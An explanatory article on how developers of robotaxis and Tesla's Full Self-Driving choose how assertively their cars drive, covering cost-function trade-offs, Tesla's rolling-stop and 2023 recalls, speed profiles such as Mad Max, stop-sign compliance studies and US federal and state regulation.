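# How robotaxi developers choose how assertively their cars drive

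## What a robotaxi's driving style decides

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car that drives itself with nobody on board responsible for driving. Companies that build robotaxis have to teach them to find their way and avoid hitting things, but they also have to decide how the cars behave around other people in traffic, where law, habit and hurry often conflict. For example, a robotaxi pulls up behind a delivery van that has stopped in the lane on a busy two-way street with its hazard lights flashing, and three cars queue behind the robotaxi. On its left is a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. Oncoming traffic arrives in bursts, and pedestrians step out between the parked cars.

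If the robotaxi waits, it delays its passenger and the three drivers behind, and eventually one of those drivers will swing out around both vehicles, which is more dangerous for anyone crossing the road. If it pulls out into the first gap in the oncoming lane, it breaks the rule against crossing the line, and an oncoming driver may have to brake. Sounding its horn would annoy the whole street, and turning round to take a longer route would inconvenience the passenger. An instruction to "drive safely" isn't enough to choose between these actions, because a careful driver could defend at least two of them.

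Assertiveness is how readily a car takes its turn, enters a gap or moves ahead instead of waiting for others. It matters most where no signal settles who goes first. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of research on how drivers interact, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights hardly influence each other, since one has a green light and the other a red. The law gives much less guidance in congested traffic. It forbids a driver changing lanes to hit anyone, but leaves open how to get others to make room.

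Driving custom fills that space. It is what drivers in a place commonly do and expect of each other, whether or not the law allows it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left, who crosses a solid white line to pass on the right. This is a minor offence, and it keeps traffic moving. They also argue that a car that follows the rules rigidly can confuse people, for example by waiting a full three seconds at a stop sign while others wonder why it doesn't go. They add that they do not claim automated cars should break the law, and a car can learn what other drivers expect without doing all of it.

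Experts disagree about whether the law settles cases like the van. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles about a car that comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has a meeting to get to, the road has double yellow lines, and the opposite lane is empty. Only one specialist, the sole expert on automated vehicle law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should pass, partly because a car following closely unsettles the cyclist. Another said that British law lets a driver overtake a cyclist who is going slower than 10 miles an hour, so the conflict might not arise there. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also uses a double yellow line to explain its more assertive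 driving.

The study is decent evidence that people in the field regard obeying the rule as one consideration among several, and safety as a much more important one. It doesn't measure what the public wants. The sample was small, and the researchers found it through their own contacts and referrals. They asked what the car would do, though some experts volunteered what it should do.

### What is there, and what to do about it

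The software has to judge whether the van is parked, waiting at the tail of a traffic jam, or about to pull away. It relies on cameras and other sensors, and on programs that classify objects and predict their movements, and its judgment can be wrong. It also has to decide what the car should do about the van, which no sensor can determine.

A robotaxi that waits behind a parked van for three minutes may have misclassified it as queueing traffic. Or it may have recognised that the van was parked, but its designers may have decided that it should never cross the lane line. A bystander can't easily tell which happened. Better recognition would fix the first problem, but the second requires someone to reconsider how strictly the car should keep to its lane.

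Answering the second question ahead of time requires value specification, which means stating in rules, numbers or training data which outcomes a system should prefer and how much of other outcomes it should give up for them. Suryana and colleagues observe that human drivers make these trade-offs by intuition, case by case, while developers have to encode them across all their vehicles. A developer who changes one number can therefore change how the whole fleet drives, which affects far more streets than one impatient human driver does. Waymo's fleet grew within a year from 700 to nearly 4,000 cars, according to GeekWeek's *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?*, a Polish news report on robotaxis that break the law.

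### Four ways to write a driving style into software

The most direct method is a list of hand-written conditions. Tesla built its recalled rolling stop, a slow pass through a stop sign without a complete halt, on seven such conditions. An engineer might similarly write that the car may go round the van if the van has stood still for 20 seconds, no oncoming vehicle is within 100 metres and nobody on foot is near the path (the figures here and in the next example are invented). Anyone with access to the list can read it, test each line and ask who approved it. The reasoning behind the numbers is harder to recover, because "20 seconds" doesn't show whose convenience the engineer was weighing against whose. Sooner or later the car will also meet a situation the list doesn't cover, such as a police officer waving traffic through or a van with a cyclist beside it.

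A cost function handles unforeseen combinations better. It is a score that the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, works out for each possible action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest score. A simple one for the van would be:

cost = a × seconds of delay + b × risk + c (only if the car crosses the line)

The developer sets the weights a, b and c. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point, crossing the line adds 30, and the extra risk of passing adds 2. If the van will be there for another 40 seconds, waiting scores 40. Passing takes 5 seconds, so it scores 5 + 2 + 30 = 37, and the car passes. If the penalty for crossing the line were 34, passing would score 41 and the car would wait. The two options tie at a penalty of 33 points, which treats crossing the line as equivalent to 33 seconds of delay for the passenger.

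That sum counted only the passenger. If the developer also counts the three drivers behind, who can follow the robotaxi round the van, waiting totals 4 × 40 = 160 points and passing totals 4 × 5 + 2 = 22 points plus the penalty. The car now waits only if the penalty is above 138, although the street and the car's perception of it are unchanged. The formula still leaves out the oncoming driver who has to brake.

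Weights are useful because they make explicit how the car trades off different people's interests, but few engineers could look at a page of them and predict what the car will do on a given corner. A developer can't avoid these trade-offs by giving safety an infinite weight. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed noted that a car that put zero risk first might not move at all. A developer can also treat fines as a weight. GeekWeek reports that Waymo collected 589 parking tickets in 2024, at a fairly low average of roughly $110 each, and treated the total of about $65,000 as an ordinary cost of business.

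Engineers can instead train a neural network to imitate recordings of human driving. Tesla writes in *Article 39*, an evidence page for European regulators, that the network in its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and that regard for traffic rules and signals emerges from that learning. Tesla calls the result "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

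If most drivers in the recordings cross the yellow line to get round stopped vans, a network that learns from them will tend to do so too, even if nobody at the developer considered it. Imitation can therefore carry over an unlawful custom without any instruction in the program for an inspector to find. The developer still makes a choice when it decides which human driving is good enough to copy. Deciding what counts as "high quality and safe" takes judgement, and driving that meets that standard may not be lawful.

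Outsiders can still watch what the car does, so the evidence about such a system is mostly statistical. Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with an overall pass rate above 99%. How much a regulator can learn about the car's manners from that rate depends on what the testers count as a pass. At least one driving practice became public because European rules required Tesla to request an exemption for it. Tesla wants the software to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases when the surrounding traffic does.

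The developer can also leave part of the decision to the user. Tesla owners can choose a speed profile, a driving-style setting that changes the car's speed and how often it changes lanes. This makes the choice visible and lets a nervous passenger have a gentler ride. But users learn little about the numbers behind each option, and the developer still decides how gentle or assertive the options can be. People in the next lane or on a crossing bear much of the burden of a more assertive setting, but they can't choose it.

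One car can combine these methods. FSD uses learned driving, a cap on speed and a user's setting, and Tesla also describes the car's path as the product of an optimisation. Asking which of the four methods a company uses may therefore get a misleading answer, and it is more useful to ask what produces a particular behaviour, such as crossing the yellow line.

### Who answers for the driving

Two cars can drive identically but differ in who is responsible for the driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains, the car may steer and control its speed, but a human must supervise. This is supervised driver assistance, which includes FSD as Tesla sells it to owners. Robotaxis are Level 4, which needs no human driver within the conditions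 the system is designed for. Tesla, which also runs robotaxis, describes the level as "a delineation of responsibility". The level depends on who must watch the road, so a very capable system can still be Level 2.

In a supervised car, the developer chooses the driving style, but the owner is responsible for it and can overrule it. Five of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed expected a human driver to resolve the cyclist problem by taking the wheel and passing. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to take over and may not be able to, so the developer's decision about the yellow line stands unless remote staff step in.

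American states have begun to set out in law who takes on the driver's legal role. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged. Any traffic citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the company that holds the state's authorisation. A privately owned automated car in personal use needs no authorisation, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

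GeekWeek recounts how police in San Bruno, California, stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn, spoke to a company representative through the car's loudspeaker, and found that they had no legal means of writing a ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary. Asperin (2026) reported in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* that the law sets no specific penalty for a company that receives many such notices. The California DMV can impose stronger sanctions through a company's licence, limiting its fleet size, locations and speed under the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Kelety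 (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

States write and enforce traffic law, license drivers and decide who may run a driverless service. By February 2026, 43 states had passed legislation on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the vehicle itself. It sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can require a recall, in which the manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect, now often through a software update. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has stressed that automated cars operate lawfully under this older federal framework, and that Congress had passed nothing specific to them beyond minor funding provisions.

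The division is clear for brakes and mirrors but much less so for software that drives, because a decision about crossing a yellow line is both conduct on the road and a property of the product. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, NHTSA's 2017 guidance, "strongly encourages" states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to the federal government alone. Federal law does bar a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. But by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, NHTSA had finished only one rule on automated vehicles, and it covered protecting occupants in a crash, not driving decisions such as how long to wait behind a van.

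NHTSA's data is also weighted towards collisions. Manufacturers must report certain crashes if the automation was running within the preceding 30 seconds, so a driving style that only delays other people, or makes them brake without contact, can go unreported. California now asks companies for data on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck, which comes closer to recording driving style. When a driving style is a safety risk, state traffic law and federal defect rules can both apply to the same behaviour. A car that passes a stop sign without stopping breaks state law at that junction, and if its developer designed it to do so, NHTSA can treat the behaviour as a defect in every car that runs the software.

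## Tesla's rolling stop and its recall

Between October 2020 and early 2022, Tesla programmed some of its cars so that they could roll past stop signs at the speed of a slow jog. The cars ran FSD Beta, a test version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla gave to selected owners, who had to supervise it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form Tesla filed with NHTSA to recall the cars, describes the feature. The recall covered 53,822 Model S, 3, X and Y cars. Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since they all ran software with the feature.

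Developers rarely publish the rules behind a driving habit, so the filing is worth reading closely. The car could roll through a junction at anything from 0.1 to 5.6 mph, but only if all seven of these conditions held:

1. The owner had enabled the behaviour in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
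4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car was meant to come to a complete stop.

### What the conditions protect and what they leave open

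Several of the conditions limit the damage if the car misjudges the junction. At an all-way stop, drivers on the crossing road should be stopping too, so a car that rolls in is unlikely to meet one travelling at full speed. The 30 mph limit reduces the danger from a driver who ignores the sign on the other road. At the ceiling of 5.6 mph (2.5 metres a second), a car braking hard on a dry road can stop in about half a metre once the brakes take hold.

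A rolling stop saves the people in the car very little time. Slowing gently from 5.6 mph to a standstill and speeding up again takes a little over a second longer than rolling through, plus however long the car stands still. Drivers queuing behind also save a little time. The list includes no comparison of the time saved with the added risk to someone crossing the road.

Tesla also didn't define "relevant", "near" or "sufficient visibility" in the filing, although its software must have calculated each somehow. The condition about cars mentions only moving ones. Read literally, it wouldn't have prevented a rolling stop at an all-way stop when a car on another road had already stopped, even though that car would usually have the right to go first. Tesla may have handled that case elsewhere in its software, but the list doesn't show whether it did.

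Only two of the conditions, the owner's setting and the car's own speed, can be checked without judging the surroundings. Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, pointed out that the rest depend on the software correctly identifying the all-way stop, the speed limits and everyone nearby. In *Tesla Recall*, an Associated Press story on CBS News, Carnegie Mellon engineering professor Philip Koopman said that towns commonly put up four-way stop signs to protect children where there is no crossing guard. He asked what happens when the software classifies a child crossing the street as not "relevant".

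A car that always stops is less exposed to this problem because it halts even if it hasn't detected the child. The protection is partial, since the car relies on the same detection when it pulls away. But stopping gives the cameras more time to detect the child, the child more time to get clear, and the supervising owner more time to brake.

### How the feature came to light

Tesla introduced the rolling stop on 20 October 2020, in a release for a limited group of early testers. On 24 October 2021, it released FSD Beta 10.3. Not Tesla App's *Update 2021.36.5.2 (FSD 10.3)* (2021) reproduces the release notes, which announced profiles that let drivers "control behaviors like rolling stops", along with following distance and lane changes. InsideEVs, an electric-car news site, quoted Tesla's descriptions of the three profiles. A car in Average or Assertive "may perform rolling stops", while the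 description of Chill didn't mention them. Tesla had therefore included an illegal manoeuvre in its Average profile as well as its most assertive one.

Tesla's filing and the Associated Press date the feature to 2020. Some press reports date it to October 2021, as Stumpf did, probably because of the arrival of the profiles. A Reuters story in Claims Journal may have added to the confusion by giving the release date as "Oct. 20" without a year. Motor Authority, which cited Reuters, gave the date as October 20, 2021. Both stories mentioned only the Assertive profile.

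The profiles didn't exist during the feature's first year, so Tesla can't have obtained owners' consent then by requiring them to enable the feature in a profile. Tesla didn't say in the filing whether early testers had another way to switch it off.

Any tester could read about the behaviour in the profile descriptions. Twitter users began asking NHTSA about it, according to Stumpf, and Reuters reported that the attention on social media prompted the agency to question Tesla. NHTSA and Tesla met on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature and its operating parameters, and Tesla decided on the recall on 20 January. By then the rolling stop had existed for 15 months, but the first meeting took place only about 11 weeks after Tesla released the profiles.

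Tesla disabled the feature through a software update that it planned to begin sending in early February. It decided on the recall the day after its second meeting with the regulator, so it overstates its own initiative when it says on its support page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that it "proactively issued" the recall.

### Is it enough that people do it too?

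Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" with the feature. He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. Tesla's conditions for the feature allowed nearly three times that speed, though Musk may have been describing what the cars typically did.

Tesla also reported that it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to the rolling stop, but without a count of how many junctions the cars rolled through, this can't show that the feature was safe. According to the Associated Press, only about 2,000 owners were testing the software in the third quarter of 2021, compared with nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. Most of the cars had therefore had the feature for a few months at most, and some of their owners may have chosen Chill. Nedelea (2022) noted in *Tesla Recall Announced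 For FSD Not Stopping At Stop Signs* that some owners saw their cars miss stops all the time while others never did.

The appeal to driving custom has much better evidence. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), the sociologist Johannes Feest watched drivers at three stop signs in Berkeley, California. He separated those who had to wait for crossing traffic from those who didn't, because a driver who stops to avoid a collision may not be stopping for the sign. Of the drivers who had to wait, 78% came to a full stop, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among drivers with no crossing traffic, 58% made a rolling stop and 22% barely slowed.

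Later studies have counted drivers in many places. AZ Bike Law's *Stop Sign Compliance*, a cycling-law site's collection of these studies, includes several with even lower rates. Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* reports a New Zealand study, and Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* gives a recent American figure. According to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, mentioned the company's own figure during a test drive that Musk broadcast in August 2023.

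| Where | Full stops | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California (Feest) | 15% | No crossing traffic |
| Gwinnett County, Georgia, 1997 (AZ Bike Law) | 7.4% | All-way stops |
| Portland, Oregon, 2006–07 (AZ Bike Law) | 22% | City count of motorists |
| New Zealand (Scoop) | 17% | No car in front |
| Colorado (Bicycle Colorado) | 55.5% | "Proper" stops at 37 signs |
| Tesla's data (InsideEVs) | 0.5% | Method not given |

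The figures aren't strictly comparable. One Canadian researcher in the AZ Bike Law collection counted a stop as complete only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is stricter than the law. The Colorado count comes from a cycling advocacy group and a company with a commercial interest in traffic cameras. Both had reason to look for violations, but they still recorded the most full stops, and their count may include drivers who stopped because someone was in the way. Tesla's 0.5% is far below most of the other figures, and it can't be checked without a definition of a stop.

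Even so, Tesla was right that most drivers don't stop fully when nobody is coming. In the Georgia count, which covered the same kind of junction as Tesla's feature, 59.3% of drivers rolled through. The feature's conditions for rolling also resemble how people decide what to do at a stop sign. Researchers at Iowa State University found that drivers at all-way stops were 7.6 times as likely to stop or roll, instead of driving straight through, when another driver was on a different approach. Feest counted speeds from 2 to 10 mph as rolling stops, so the feature's 5.6 mph limit was an ordinary speed for one.

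Feest thought one could argue that the "living law" permits rolling stops. The Berkeley police seemed to agree, since fewer than 3% of their citations for moving violations in 1966 were for stop signs. But Feest kept this separate from the question of whether drivers obeyed the written rule, and most of them did not.

The written rule matters here because Tesla designed its software to break it, unlike a driver who rolls through a stop sign in a hurry. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, told the Associated Press that it knew of no state where a rolling stop was legal. Its executive director, Jonathan Adkins, said Tesla should not be "taking advantage of some of our worst behaviors on the road". The owner still bore the legal risk. InsideEVs describes a Tesla driver who was cited for a stop-sign violation while using FSD and couldn't get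 the citation dropped, even with a lawyer's help.

The fact that many drivers do it also doesn't prove that rolling stops are safe. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of drivers with diabetes, repeats older estimates that about 700,000 crashes a year happen at American stop-sign junctions and that violations cause nearly 70% of them. By contrast, AZ Bike Law quotes a Kansas study of rural two-way stops, whose researchers mostly blamed drivers who failed to see oncoming cars or misjudged their speed. Neither finding isolates the added risk of rolling slowly through an empty all-way stop. That risk could be very small, but nobody has published a good estimate of it.

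Automated cars that copy human drivers' habits can also change those habits. The New Zealand researcher, Gilbey, found that 11% of drivers stopped when they were following a car that hadn't stopped, compared with 17% when no car was in front. Following a car that did stop made no difference. If drivers respond to automated cars in the same way, a large fleet that rolls through stop signs could make other drivers slightly less likely to stop, while a fleet that stops wouldn't affect them.

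Custom does least to justify the setting to people outside the car, who had no say in it and couldn't tell which setting an approaching Tesla was using. Legislators have publicly relaxed the stop-sign rule for cyclists. Hammon (2024), in *Research*, reports an Oregon State University study which found that laws letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs don't lead riders or motorists to act unsafely. The result doesn't carry over to cars, which are much heavier. But people affected by a change in the law can at least argue about it before it takes effect, whereas Tesla made a similar change for its own cars in a software release.

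### How a working feature became a defect

NHTSA said that federal law bars carmakers from selling vehicles with defects that create an unreasonable safety risk, and that these defects can include "intentional design choices that are unsafe". On that reading, Tesla's rolling stop could be a defect even though it worked as its engineers intended and nothing had gone wrong in the everyday sense of the word.

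NHTSA therefore didn't need a federal standard for stopping at stop signs, and Tesla named none in the filing. The agency didn't have to enforce state traffic law either. In its letter to Tesla, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the agency wrote that failing to stop "can increase the risk of a crash". State law still affects that risk indirectly, because it shapes what other people at the junction expect a car to do.

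The letter also reminded Tesla that a manufacturer that reports a safety defect may not sell the affected vehicles until it fixes them. This can be a powerful threat, but it had little force here because Tesla didn't install the feature on new cars in production and could switch it off remotely in the others.

Tesla made the recall decision itself, so no court tested NHTSA's reasoning. A court might have found it hard to decide whether the rolling stop was unreasonably risky, because the answer depends on what the car is compared with. A Tesla that rolled only at slow, apparently empty junctions could have been safer than an ordinary driver. Compared with the same Tesla making a full stop, however, rolling saves the passenger only a second or two, which makes any added risk to a child in the road difficult to justify. NHTSA's position fits the second comparison better, although it never published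 a calculation for either.

### The 2023 recall

On 25 January 2023, after Tesla had disabled the feature, NHTSA asked for another recall because it had concerns about how FSD Beta handled four situations: stop signs, late yellow lights, changes in the speed limit, and turn-only lanes that the car left in order to go straight. Tesla agreed on 7 February to recall 362,758 cars, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", as it wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

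Tesla and NHTSA described the stop-sign problem differently. Tesla referred to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the junction. NHTSA's notice, which Electrek (2023) quoted, described a car "entering a stop sign-controlled intersection without coming to a complete stop". Tesla's wording suggests that the car stopped, but too briefly for an observer to be sure, while NHTSA's suggests that it sometimes didn't stop at all.

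Tesla also wrote that the car could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". Law and custom conflict at an empty junction, where the law requires a full stop but most drivers don't make one. A Tesla that hardly paused was following the custom, but NHTSA relied on the law. The agency had tested the software itself and concluded that it created an unreasonable risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws", according to Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*. This tied illegality to the safety defect more directly than the agency's 2022 letter had. Musk called it "anachronistic and just flat wrong" to describe a software update as a recall.

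Tesla's 2023 fix is much harder to inspect than its 2022 one. In 2022 Tesla listed the conditions for a rolling stop and removed the feature. In 2023 it promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", and its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, identified the fix only by software version. Many owners believed that NHTSA had imposed a minimum stopping time. In 2024 AlanSubie4Life, a member of the Tesla Motors Club forum, cautioned that there was little evidence for this, and that all anyone could tell was that the agency wanted the car to actually stop.

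### Teaching a network to stop

Tesla then replaced most of the hand-written driving code, more than 300,000 lines of it, with a neural network trained on human driving. The new software, version 12, had no rolling-stop function to disable. On the broadcast test drive in August 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping.

In 2020 Tesla had to write code to make its cars roll through stop signs. A system that imitates human drivers would be expected to do so without that code, if Tesla's figure is right and only one driver in 200 stops fully. By 2023 Tesla had to train its cars specifically not to roll through. InsideEVs reported that the company had "artificially trained" the system to obey the sign, and Musk said regulators had insisted on it. Teslarati, citing Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, reported that federal officials were also studying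 whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping at stop signs.

The software appears to make full stops in 2026, at least in ordinary use. In CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026), Fritz Hasler describes three months with a new Model Y, mostly in rural Wisconsin. His car stops completely, then either waits about 1.5 seconds before going or leaves as soon as the last crossing car has passed. One careful owner's experience doesn't show how the car behaves in every setting, and there are reports of rolled stops under Mad Max, Tesla's fastest profile. In a later investigation of possible traffic violations, NHTSA asked Tesla for information on every version of FSD, including its stop-sign control.

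In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, recruited mainly through online owners' groups. After the first recall, some found the full stops unnatural and slow, and one used FSD Beta less as a result. Others took over because the car rolled through stops. An owner writing for Torque News about version 12 said that each stop felt like five seconds, though he knew it was shorter, and worried that the driver behind would lose patience.

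In a complaint listed in CarComplaintData's *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, a Model Y owner raised concerns about safety as well as time. He wrote that the car stops at the sign, creeps forward to see and then stops again, sometimes more than once, and that drivers behind have nearly hit it "countless times". He wanted the car to make one full stop where it can see the crossing road, as human drivers do.

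These accounts are voluntary, so they show that the wait annoys some people but not how common that is. Hasler called the wait "perhaps just a minor annoyance". He usually skips it by lightly pressing the accelerator when he can see that no traffic is coming.

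## Tesla's speed profiles and Waymo's posted-limit policy

Speed limits create the same conflict as stop signs, but it lasts for the whole trip. On many roads most drivers go slightly over the limit, and the police usually don't stop them. An automated car on such a road can keep to the limit while other cars queue behind it or pass it, or it can match their speed and break the law. Tesla gives its American owners five speed profiles, some of which take the car well over the limit. Waymo said in December 2025 that its robotaxis would keep to the posted limit on freeways.

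### Five profiles in place of a number

Before Tesla released version 14 of FSD in October 2025, owners could set a speed offset, the most the car would go over the detected limit. A Model Y owner gave 10% and 15% as examples in a complaint to NHTSA (vindecoder.site, *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint*, 2025). On a road with a 50 km/h limit, a 10% offset capped the car at 55 km/h.

Version 14 has no such cap. Owners instead choose a speed profile: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry or Mad Max. Each drives faster and changes lanes more readily than the one before. Tesla added Mad Max, a name it had used before, in version 14.1.2. The OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in a public log of AI hazards, dates its return to October 2025.

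Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, describes driving with the profiles in Quebec in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*. He writes that Sloth, which stays under the limit, and Chill are both too slow for him. He prefers Standard, which cruises at 111 km/h on the highway. He finds Hurry too fast and calls Mad Max "just stupid". These are one owner's impressions, but they point to a general problem with presets. Owners can tell from the names which profile is faster, but not how fast the car will go.

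Lambert found this out in July 2026, when FSD took his car to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and a police officer caught it on radar. He had switched FSD on less than two minutes earlier to show it to friends. He says the car was using the Standard profile, but his video shows only that FSD was active, because Tesla's dashcam doesn't record the profile. He also says he would have set the old offset to 15 km/h over the limit, so the car would have stopped accelerating at 65 km/h.

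He based that margin on his estimate that police in Quebec tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over the limit. A commenter on his article stays within 5 mph over because fines in his area rise sharply at 10. Both men chose their margins to limit their risk of a ticket, and such margins may be too high to be safe for pedestrians. Still, the offset gave the driver, who would pay any fine, a firm cap on the car's speed.

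Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has declined to bring back the user-set speed limit. According to Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph*, he called it an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a common fix that causes more problems than it solves. Tesla would rather make FSD "smarter". He has a point, because a margin that suits an empty main road is far too much beside a playground, and a good driver adjusts. But the software could still slow down under a cap, which would only prevent it from going faster than the owner chose.

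### How far over, and how often

We know Tesla intends FSD to exceed the speed limit at times because the company has asked European regulators to allow it. It's much less clear how often the cars exceed the limit and by how much.

Most of the public evidence comes from individual owners. A Model Y owner complained to NHTSA that version 14.1.3 "often speeds on highways" in the Standard profile and changes lanes aggressively to pass slower cars. The agency publishes such complaints without verifying them. In Parker, Colorado, police stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver insisted that the car had been driving. It is uncertain which software was running. Electrek quotes the driver as blaming "auto assist", while TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* gives the term as "Autopilot", the name of an older and simpler Tesla system.

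A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2026) reprinted, draws on nine former Tesla data labellers, who watched clips from customers' cars and marked good and bad driving to help train FSD. Five said the clips regularly showed speeding. One said cars were regularly going 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced Mad Max. Another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Five people described the same general pattern, which is fairly strong evidence that FSD often speeds. The striking numbers are weaker evidence, since each comes from one former employee and Reuters did not see the videos. The labellers' accounts also cannot show what share of trips involve speeding, because the labellers saw only the clips managers assigned them, and a team that looks for bad driving will see a lot of it. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

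The labellers also said that engineers and others above them treated speeding as a low-priority problem. If so, this may matter more than any single clip, because a network that learns from human driving will pick up human speeding unless someone decides to train it out, as Tesla did with stop signs. Giving that work a low priority is a decision about how much the speed limit counts, even if nobody at the company wrote it down as one. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Under that system, faults that draw public attention get corrected sooner than familiar ones such as speeding.

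### What the driver's responsibility settles

On 24 October 2025, NHTSA said that it had contacted Tesla for information about the company's Mad Max mode. The agency added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*). Tesla did not immediately comment. It had reposted a social media message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and recommended it to anyone running late.

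Under the agency's statement, the driver gets the ticket. The police in Parker told the driver in their case the same thing, and Lambert paid his fine without mentioning FSD to the officer. This responsibility gives owners a reason to choose a gentler profile or to take over when the car goes too fast.

It does much less for people outside the car, who can't tell which profile an approaching Tesla is using. If the car hits them, the driver's liability may help pay for the injury but comes too late to prevent it. Tesla sets the speeds for each profile but doesn't pay the fines, and a ticket changes only one driver's behavior. After Lambert got his ticket, he stopped using FSD on side streets, while every other car with the same software kept the same Standard profile.

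NHTSA opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025, before it asked about Mad Max. Its opening notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 reports, which involve 14 crashes and 23 injured people. Most of the reports describe cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

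The notice also describes the driver as fully responsible at all times. The agency is nevertheless investigating whether FSD can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise it. For example, a driver may have a second or less to react if the car stops at a red light and then drives into the junction.

This reasoning doesn't apply well to speeding. When a car accelerates to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the driver has several seconds to notice and can check the speedometer. The easier it is for a driver to step in, the more reasonable it is to hold the driver responsible, and the harder it is to argue that the software made their supervision ineffective. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the list of questions it sent Tesla in December, names violations involving red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, but not speeding. The agency said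 in October that it might consider other kinds of violation, and it asked Tesla to describe every warning that FSD gives when it does something that may break a traffic law. That question could cover speeding, because Lambert says version 14 keeps the old offset as a warning but no longer uses it to limit the car's speed.

NHTSA could also argue that a speed profile that drives 20 mph over the limit is an unsafe design choice and therefore a defect, as it did with the rolling stop in 2022. But Tesla's cars still had the Mad Max profile in August 2026, ten months after the agency asked about it.

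### Robotaxis in school zones

A robotaxi has no human driver to hold responsible. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who notices it speeding can't brake. Tesla is responsible for the car's speed as both its designer and its operator.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Videos appeared to show them going over the speed limit, and NHTSA contacted the company a day after the launch, according to Liberal.gr's *Τα ρομποταξί έχουν ήδη τραβήξει την προσοχή των ομοσπονδιακών ρυθμιστικών φορέων ασφαλείας*, a Greek news report based on TechCrunch's. In its statement, the agency discussed enforcing the law on manufacturers and did not mention a responsible driver. Each car had a Tesla safety monitor, but in the passenger seat.

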